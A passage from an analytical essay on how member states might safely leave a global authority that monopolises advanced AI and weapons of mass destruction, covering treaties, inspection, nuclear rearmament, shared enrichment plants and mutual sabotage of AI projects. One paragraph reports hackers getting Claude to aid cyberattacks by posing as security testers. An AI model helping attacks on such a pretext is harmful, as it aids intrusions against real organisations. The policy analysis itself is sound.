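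The Baltic states made plans of this kind in 1991. On 28 February Lithuania's parliament declared that an occupier's laws would be invalid, forbade officials to cooperate and asked citizens to rely mainly on nonviolent resistance. It also let citizens defend themselves by any available means, and Sharp feared that turning to violence could weaken the campaign. Under an Estonian plan, people would take down street signs and house numbers and film what Soviet forces did. Latvia's parliament created a centre for nonviolent resistance that June but did not fund it after independence.

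Lithuania had already shown how refusal to cooperate could work. On the night in January 1991 when Soviet troops stormed the television tower in Vilnius, a pro-Soviet committee announced that it had taken power. Petrauskaite (2021) recounts in *Non-violent civil resistance against military force* that most government institutions and local councils stayed loyal to the elected government, so the committee had few officials who would carry out its orders. Even so, 14 unarmed people died and 604 were hurt.

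Civilian-based defence comes closer than any army to what the proposal needs. It can stop an authority from governing a country, but the authority could still destroy a forbidden laboratory or plant there with a missile.

But the method works only if the occupier needs people's cooperation. It would not stop an authority from cutting off a member's fuel, as Moscow did to Lithuania in 1990.

### Against nuclear weapons or stronger AI

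An authority with nuclear weapons could not always stop a member without them from leaving. The United States failed in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against opponents without nuclear weapons. Neither thought winning was worth using a nuclear bomb. But an authority's nuclear weapons could discourage other countries from sending troops to help the member, as Russia's did in Ukraine. And if the authority believed that the member was about to build something that could kill everyone, it might accept almost any loss to stop the member.

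An authority with far stronger AI than its members would probably be harder to resist. Much of a weak state's protection comes from the attacker's fear that its own soldiers will die or refuse to fire on civilians. Autonomous weapons could remove both fears. AI might also run the railways and offices that Sharp expected local people to abandon, and find the small units that Afheldt wanted to hide. In the model of coercion, the authority's losses from using force, *C*, would fall and its chance of success, *p*, would rise. A member with only rifles and trained civilians might then have little more protection than a disarmed one.

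### Permitted amounts of poison and disease

Two treaties already try to ban weapons of mass killing while allowing work on protection against them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets each member hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. Armies need small amounts to test masks, detectors and antidotes. International inspectors check the plants that make the agents.

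One tonne is tiny compared with the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that Russia declared, but it is still dangerous. In 1995 a Japanese cult killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo underground with a few litres of impure sarin.

By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, but some members cheated. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Britain concluded that Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, less than a year after Russia said it had destroyed its last chemical weapons. Neither case is known to have involved the one tonne of such agents that each member may keep for permitted purposes. Members seem to have kept their declared stocks within that limit, but the limit provides no way to detect hidden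 stocks.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or peaceful purposes, but it sets no limit by weight and has no inspectorate. A weight limit would not help much, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small sample within days.

The Soviet Union signed this treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, part of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

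Honest protective work can also look like weapons work. In 2001 journalists revealed that the United States had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant for growing bacteria, in order to study the threat. Later that year, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory had sent them.

### When inspectors can tell the difference

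Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* offers an explanation for why the chemical treaty could have inspectors and the biological one could not. The explanation depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and economies use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widespread, that access reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty.

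They applied this to 24 technologies, which made 29 cases because some technologies changed over time. Battleships looked so different from merchant ships that the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Uranium plants look much the same whether they serve power stations or bombs, but they are separate from the rest of the military, so governments can let inspectors in without revealing much else. Chemical weapons also have few military uses, but the chemical industry is widespread. Companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets, while armies had less to lose from being inspected.

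Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is widely used. They place modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern space technology in this zone. Of these, only biotechnology had a treaty limiting its military use, and that treaty had no verification system.

A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart. In the 1960s Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger, so the superpowers could limit missiles without inspecting each other's space programmes. The uses of satellite technology became harder to distinguish. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of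 talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The theory fits much of this history, but some of the cases it fits are weak tests of it. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support, though governments had little reason to want a treaty on them.

Inspectors would work for the authority that a member might one day have to resist, so a member thinking about exit would have a further reason to care how widely it used a technology. Inspectors in a uranium plant would learn little about the member's air defences, but with free access to its drone factories and military software, they could learn how to defeat its drones and software. A member could therefore open its nuclear plants to inspection much more safely than its computers.

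Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because a system's purpose may be visible only in its code and because armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. Draft agreements avoid part of this problem by counting chips and operations, which could limit how powerful a new model becomes. But counting operations cannot show whether somebody is using a finished model to protect a power grid or attack one. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might control how states use such technology instead of what they possess. They accept that others could then respond only after the harm was done, which would be useless if the first misuse killed everyone.

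### Can cyber defence spread without attack?

A departing member would want AI to protect its power grid, banks and communications from the authority's hackers. But somebody has to find a software flaw before it can be repaired, and an attacker can use the same discovery to break in.

In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest between AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, and they also found 18 real flaws. The teams then began releasing their systems for anyone to use. Small countries could now use these tools to protect themselves, but criminals could also use them to look for flaws that nobody had repaired yet.

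Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers got Claude to help by posing as employees of a security company testing its clients' defences. Their requests looked legitimate because real defenders ask for much the same things.

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to selected companies and software maintainers. An authority that controlled such a model could also choose who received it first, and might leave out a member that had given notice that it was leaving.

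A simple calculation shows why equal access matters. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds a share *a* of them, the defender independently finds and repairs a share *d*, and the attacker can use only the ones that the defender missed. The number left open to attack is

100*a*(1 − *d*).

Suppose a member's software has 100 flaws, and the member and an attacker search for them independently. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the member hasn't found and fixed. If each side finds 10 percent, the attacker can use about nine flaws. If each finds half, it can use about 25, but if each finds 99 percent, it can use only about one. Better AI for everyone could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019. But if the attacker is the authority, and its AI finds 99 percent while the member's finds half, the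 authority can use about 50.

Defensive AI would protect a member well only if it were nearly as good as the authority's. A member with AI that good would also have a powerful means of attack, and the authority would no longer have a monopoly. The cyber capability needed to defend an exit is therefore very hard to separate from the capability to do great harm.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

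Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in a November 2023 essay that inventors should concentrate on technology that makes defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software, and power and communications that keep working in a disaster. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent. He argues that people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful central government to protect them.

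Some of these technologies would also make a catastrophe less deadly. Air filters and rapid vaccine production would make a country harder to threaten with disease and would reduce deaths from epidemics that began elsewhere. An authority would have good reason to help every member acquire them.

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some future discovery might make mass destruction so easy that no defence could keep up, and that preventing it might require worldwide surveillance and policing. Defensive technology also takes time to install. A government could not put filters in every school and office in a year, but dangerous AI might arrive that quickly.

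Buterin answered a version of this objection in July 2025, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI may kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. He argued that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. This criticism is fair if other countries have good AI of their own, but they would not have it under an authority with a monopoly of advanced AI.

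In January 2025 he had also accepted that defensive technology might not be ready in time, and suggested a fallback. Large AI chips would run only if they received new signatures every week from three international bodies. Every chip would need the same signatures, so the bodies could not stop one country's chips alone. This would protect a departing member from the selective shutdown that other licensing schemes allow, but the bodies could stop a lone violator's chips only by stopping everyone's.

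The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that the member has no stronger protector.

| Capability | Value for exit | Catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|
| Food, fuel, medicine and non-nuclear power | High against blockade | Very low |
| Vaccines, air filters and masks | Moderate, mainly against threats of disease or poison | Very low; reduces deaths from attacks and epidemics |
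| Trained civilian resistance | High against occupation, low against bombing or blockade | Very low |
| Infantry, mines and anti-tank weapons | High against invasion | Low, though a government can use them against minorities |
| Air defences | High against bombing | Low directly, but can protect a forbidden plant |
| Tanks, bombers and long-range drones | Moderate; can retake land or help another member | Moderate; can threaten neighbours |
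| One tonne of nerve agent | Low; useful for testing protection | Could kill thousands |
| Laboratories that handle dangerous germs | Low to moderate; help to develop vaccines | Could kill millions |
| AI that finds software flaws | High if nearly as good as the authority's | High; also finds targets for attack |
| Large clusters of AI chips | High for self-sufficiency | Unknown, possibly extinction |
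| Uranium enrichment plants | Uncertain; may deter or provoke an attack | High; can supply material for bombs |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high once secure, but dangerous to acquire | Could kill many millions |

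## Is any arrangement between full monopoly and national armament stable?

Grain stores and infantry would help a member leave, and they would pose little risk to the rest of the world. But a member that wants electricity from its own reactors, or hospitals that run on its own AI, will also keep some of what it needs to build something forbidden. An arrangement that allows this must keep both other countries and the member safe.

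### Two conditions

Other governments need time to notice that a member is building a forbidden weapon, *D*, and more time to respond, *R*. They are safe only if the member's breakout time, *B*, is longer than the two together:

*B* > *D* + *R*.

The member can leave only if coercing it would cost the centre more than the centre expects to gain. In the model used so far, that means

*C* > *pV*.

The more dual-use capability a member keeps, the more easily it meets the second condition and the less easily it meets the first.

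In an invented example, members can keep up to ten units of dual-use industry. A member with no units would need 24 months to break out, and each unit shortens that by two months. Other governments need 12 months to detect a breakout and respond. When the centre coerces a member with no units, it always succeeds and loses 2. Each unit lowers the chance of success by five percentage points and adds 1.5 to the centre's losses. In the third column, keeping the member in the authority is worth 10 to the centre. In the last column, each unit adds 1 to that value because the centre also fears what the member could build outside.

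| Units kept | Breakout time (months) | Centre's expected gain from coercion | Centre's loss from coercion | Expected gain if the centre fears the leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 14 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 10 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 11.1 |

If the centre is not afraid, any amount between four and six units meets both conditions. A member with three units cannot leave, and one with seven could finish its weapon before anyone responded.

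If the centre is afraid, a member needs slightly more than six units to be safe from coercion. But at six units its breakout time has already fallen to 12 months, so no amount meets both conditions. Nobody could measure these quantities that precisely, and governments could easily miss a narrow range even if one existed.

### The force that stops a breakout

The authority could try to widen the range by responding faster. Suppose it stations troops near the members' plants, which cuts its response time by three months. Members could then keep up to 7.5 units. But the same troops could arrest the government of a member that was leaving lawfully. If their presence lowers the centre's losses from coercion by 3, a frightened centre would still coerce any member with fewer than about 7.9 units, so again no amount works.

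Some forces are better at stopping a breakout than at holding a country. An authority with bombers but no army might destroy a departing member's enrichment plant and still have to let the member leave, because bombers cannot govern a city. However, bombing can also make a government give in, as it did over Kosovo in 1999.

The other members could instead respond by building the same weapon themselves. The authority would then not need an army ready to invade its members. The most detailed plans for such an arrangement concern nuclear weapons.

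### Disarmament with the ability to rearm

The American writer Jonathan Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without creating a world government, which he thought almost nobody wanted. In *The Abolition* (1984) he argued that knowledge of how to build the bomb would survive disarmament and could deter cheating, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". If one country rearmed, the countries it threatened would do the same, so it would gain nothing.

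*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces this idea to the strategic balance that planners wanted between atomic plants in 1946. Schell's treaty would have let countries keep considerable preparations for making bombs, at an agreed level of readiness. It would also have allowed defences against missiles and aircraft. A country that cheated would have had only a small, untested force, built in secret, to use against large defences that other countries had tested openly.

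Michael Mazarr, an American defence analyst, edited a book in 1997 on what he called *virtual nuclear arsenals*. Countries would take their weapons apart and store the warheads, missiles, guidance systems and bomb material separately. They could put a few dozen weapons back together within days or weeks. Under Schell's proposal, countries would have no warheads to reassemble, so they would probably need longer.

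The United States has already replaced some of its ready nuclear weapons with the ability to field more later. Since the 1990s it has cut the number of warheads ready for use while keeping others in storage in case relations with Russia worsened. Ford, a former American arms-control official, notes that the Obama administration expected modernised factories to let it keep fewer stored warheads too. But the United States still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so its experience is a poor guide to a world with none.

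Such an arrangement would be much better than a full monopoly for a member that wanted to leave, because the member would already have the means to rearm and no central army could stop it. It would still be exposed until its first bombs were ready, and a country without nuclear industry would gain no protection of its own. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested that such countries could ally with a former nuclear power. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz doubted that anyone would believe a promise to build a bomb for an ally's sake, since many people had questioned American promises even when the United States had thousands of warheads.

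### Races to rearm

Schelling warned in a 1962 article that countries without nuclear weapons might race to rearm in a crisis. He developed the point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) quotes at length. If one of two disarmed rivals could rearm faster, it could expect to dominate the other. Each would therefore try to destroy the other's nuclear plants as soon as war began, and could do so with ordinary explosives, commandos or saboteurs.

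Schelling pointed out in 2009 that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. After abolition, a country that had made them before might need only weeks. The first to rearm could bomb its rival's plants, threaten to bomb them unless the rival let inspectors in, or attack the rival's leaders and demand surrender. Governments would foresee this and keep plans for rapid rearmament and lists of enemy plants to attack, so Schelling concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis."

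Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, was especially worried about hidden bombs. Ten hidden bombs would matter little between rivals with a thousand each, but could be decisive if everyone else had none. Waltz worried about quick attacks on territory. A country might seize a city before its victim could rearm, and the victim would then have to decide whether one city was worth a nuclear war.

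Supporters of these plans have tried to answer such warnings by proposing to make the means of rearming hard to destroy. Drell and Jeanloz suggested burying the plants deep underground and spreading them out. If the plants could survive an attack, the country that rearmed first would gain little by striking, and the slower one would not have to rush.

Ford objects that a country would have to protect a chain that includes its bomb material, assembly plants, missiles, transport and communications. An attacker could stop rearmament by breaking any link. If a chain has five links and each has an 80 percent chance of surviving an attack, the whole chain has a 33 percent chance. Three independent chains would raise the chance that at least one survived to about 70 percent, but they would cost more and give inspectors more places to check.

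Another answer is to make every country able to rearm equally fast. Mazarr wanted to prevent any state from rushing to a large lead. But countries differ in their industry and skills, and each would have reason to practise or to do some of the work secretly.

Making every country slow to arm would give diplomats more time, but it would also allow larger secret leads. If a cheat can secretly do half the work in advance, its lead is one week when arming takes two weeks, and six months when it takes a year. Slow arming therefore requires better inspection, while fast arming leaves governments little time to find out whether an alarm is false.

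Mazarr also thought countries were unlikely to plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford finds this too hopeful, because a government that believed it had a brief lead might change its plans. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command expert who had studied Ukraine's arsenal, argued that weapons rebuilt early in a crisis would stabilize the rest of the race to rearm. Ford replies that if real weapons make a crisis calmer, it is hard to see why countries should have dismantled them.

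In a reply to Schelling, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that a few nuclear weapons are of little use for defeating armies. Great powers would have had to accept this before they disarmed, so they would be less eager to rearm in a crisis and less frightened if a rival did. They would also have set up a system for responding quickly to violations with conventional forces. The first part of this argument is plausible for a limited war, though a government about to lose its capital might think differently. The response system brings back the central force that could also stop a lawful exit.

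Governments might also respond too slowly to violations. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, noted that Allied inspectors had ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles because acknowledging them would have forced their governments to make hard choices. An American president might prefer to doubt evidence of a violation because restarting bomb production might prompt dozens of other countries to do the same. Michael O'Hanlon (Brookings, 2012) argues that an abolition treaty would need clear rules on when major powers could rearm after a violation. Such rules could save months of argument, but governments would still have to agree that a violation had happened.

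Schelling suggested one way to stop a race that had already begun. The rivals could quickly agree that each would build a small arsenal, with the disarmament inspectors checking the numbers. That might prevent a nuclear war, but it would also end disarmament.

### Inspection and the risk of attack

Better inspection would shorten the time needed to detect a breakout, so members could safely keep more military capability. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a member might refuse inspection. They model a state that could arm secretly and a rival that wants to check that it has not. Inspections must be thorough enough to make cheating unattractive without revealing so much about the state's defences that the rival would do better to attack than to keep the agreement.

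In the model, a secret effort to arm costs the state *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, inspectors catch it with probability *τ*. *G* is how much better off the state would be armed than caught and punished, *S* is what the two sides together save by having an agreement, and *δ* again discounts the next period. The rival can offer the state a large enough reward for honesty only if

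*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

If *λ* is 0.1, *δ* is 0.9, *k* is 1, *G* is 40 and *S* is 5.3, inspectors need about an even chance of catching an unfinished effort in each period. A state with more advanced technology is more likely to succeed quickly, so it needs closer inspection. A member that keeps more capability to leave must therefore let inspectors see more.

Suppose inspectors need at least 50 visits a year to deter cheating, but 30 visits would reveal enough about the country's air defences to make attacking it worthwhile. No number of visits would satisfy both sides, so an agreement would be impossible. If the nuclear plants were far from any military base, it might take 80 visits to learn that much, and any number from 50 to 79 would work.

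Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. American officials could not be sure that the programmes had ended, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not limit its forces without inspections of Germany. The naval treaties of those years avoided this problem because spies could count warships without inspections.

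Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict between openness and security, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could let inspectors go anywhere. This is encouraging for uranium plants, but much less so for data centres, where inspectors would learn more about a member's defences.

A global authority would make the problem worse if its inspectors reported to the commanders who might later stop a member from leaving, because their reports would raise *p*, the chance that coercion works, and lower *C*. The authority could keep inspectors and commanders in separate bodies and tell the commanders only whether the member had complied. But the member would have to trust that separation, and a commander planning an attack would have a strong reason to break it. Politics can also change what governments will accept. Vaynman's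 later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network (2026).

### Shared enrichment plants

Several countries could own a dangerous plant together, so that foreign staff working there every day would notice cheating quickly. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium jointly. Their company, Urenco, still runs a plant in each country, and neither the Netherlands nor Germany has ever built a nuclear bomb.

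Urenco's partners also found a way to spread enrichment without spreading the knowledge behind it. Since 2011, France has used centrifuges of Urenco's design under an agreement that lets its operators run the machines but not learn how to make them, which the industry calls a *black box*. This has worked well in France, but France already had nuclear weapons and so had little reason to steal the design.

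But centrifuge designs have leaked from Urenco's contractors more than once. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied designs and took them home. Pakistan used them to make bomb material, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In the late 1980s former engineers of MAN, a German contractor, passed Urenco designs to Iraq, and a German court convicted one of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason.

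A black box also cannot stop a host country from seizing a working plant. The host could not build more centrifuges, but good ones can run for decades with little maintenance. The small plant in the earlier worked example needed almost a year to enrich natural uranium for one bomb. Urenco's plant in New Mexico has roughly a thousand times that capacity and could do the same work in about eight hours, though the host would first need to rearrange the pipework between the centrifuges, which would take much longer. The partners could fit devices that wrecked the machines if the host seized them, but then the host could not keep the plant after a lawful exit.

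A partner that did not host a plant would have no such insurance. In the 1970s Iran lent France a billion dollars for a shared enrichment plant and acquired a 10 percent interest in it. After the 1979 revolution the two governments quarrelled over the money and the contract, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment company in the spring of 2025. Iran would have been a partner along with Arab states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They could not agree on where to put the plant. Iran was willing to consider a shared plant on its own soil, but the United States wanted enrichment in Iran to stop. Israel attacked Iran in June, before the negotiators had settled the question, and the idea came up again in the talks before the war of February 2026.

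The plant's location would have determined what Iran kept if it left the partnership. Iran would have lost its fuel supply if the plant had been in Oman, but its government could have seized a plant in Iran, although the Arab engineers there would have raised the alarm. Their presence might also have deterred Israel or the United States from bombing the plant, because an attack would have risked killing citizens of friendly countries.

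Sealed centrifuges would have added little in Iran's case, because its engineers already knew how to build their own. Joint ownership also would not have accounted for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent or revealed a secret plant elsewhere. It would work better for a country that had not yet learned to enrich uranium, but that country would have to accept that its partners could cut off its supply.

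### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another without a global authority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers already deter one another from building superintelligence, because each can sabotage the others' projects. It calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government might first spy on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its power supply or cooling. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres or threaten other targets.

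They reject a monopoly because rivals would attack the project before it succeeded. They also reject a voluntary halt, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could check that everyone had stopped. They don't expect a state to escape sabotage by building underground, either. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and its owner would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff.

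In this arrangement a state keeps its chips and its army and has no treaty to leave. But it cannot opt out of the threat of sabotage, even if it never agreed to any limit. A small country could lose an important data centre because a great power misjudged what the centre was being used for.

Critics, including Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND in March 2025, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Under nuclear deterrence, a country faces the threat of retaliation after it attacks. Sabotage would come before any attack, while the other side was still building, so it is closer to preventively bombing a nuclear plant. The target might retaliate, and two nuclear-armed states could end up at war.

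The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments may not be able to tell how close a rival is. They can count data centres, but an important advance may come from a better algorithm. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, thought that states would need earlier and clearer limits, because sabotage might come too late once AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Both objections concern the first condition, that breakout must take longer than detection and response. Destroying a data centre may also achieve little if its owner has already copied the model elsewhere.

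Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff needs careful maintenance and should not last for decades. They suggest announcing in advance which actions would provoke which response, and building data centres away from cities. They also suggest inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site was building a forbidden model, which might ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Rivals could also install a joint off-switch. However, an arrangement with inspections and a switch would begin to resemble the agreements it was supposed to make unnecessary.

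Companies have trained much stronger models since March 2025, and no government is publicly known to have crippled a rival's project. That may mean that no project has yet frightened a rival enough to provoke sabotage, or that governments are less able or willing to carry it out than the theory assumes.

### When members leave or the authority turns tyrannical

The arrangements differ most in what happens after somebody breaks with them.

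| Arrangement | One member leaves | Several leave | The authority becomes tyrannical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monopoly | The authority can stop it | They may make the authority ungovernable, but cannot match its weapons | Members must rely on revolt, refusal to cooperate or divisions inside the authority |
| Members can rearm | It is exposed until its first bombs are ready | Probably a race to rearm | Members can rearm if their plants survive |
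| Shared plants | A host may keep a plant, while others lose their supply | The partnership breaks up and hosts have an advantage | Hosts can seize plants, while others need a host's protection |
| Deterrence by sabotage | There is no treaty to leave, but a state that races risks attack | Rivals may be unable to sabotage every project in time | There is no authority, but the winner of a race could become one |

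A single exit may cause others. Suppose an authority has ten members. The first leaves for its own reasons, the second leaves once one member has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on until all ten have left. If the second member had been willing to wait until two others had gone, only the first would have left. The two groups of governments are almost identical, so nobody could reliably predict which authority would survive.

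The danger depends on what departing members keep. If they keep only food stores and ordinary armies, the authority can lose several and still control the forbidden technology among the rest. If each can rearm within weeks, the departure of two rivals may be enough to start an arms race. An authority could reduce this risk by lengthening members' breakout times as tensions rose, but a member that was already afraid would be unlikely to give up equipment then.

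A tyrannical authority would probably try to disarm members before they could use what they had kept. It could declare more of their equipment dangerous and order one member at a time to surrender it, while each of the others hoped to be left alone. In May 1990, the Yugoslav army collected the republics' weapons under the pretext of keeping them safe, and most local commanders complied. Members could guard against this by fixing in the charter what each may keep and requiring most members to consent to any change. They would also have to treat an unlawful seizure from one member as a threat to all, and be willing to act while they still had the means.
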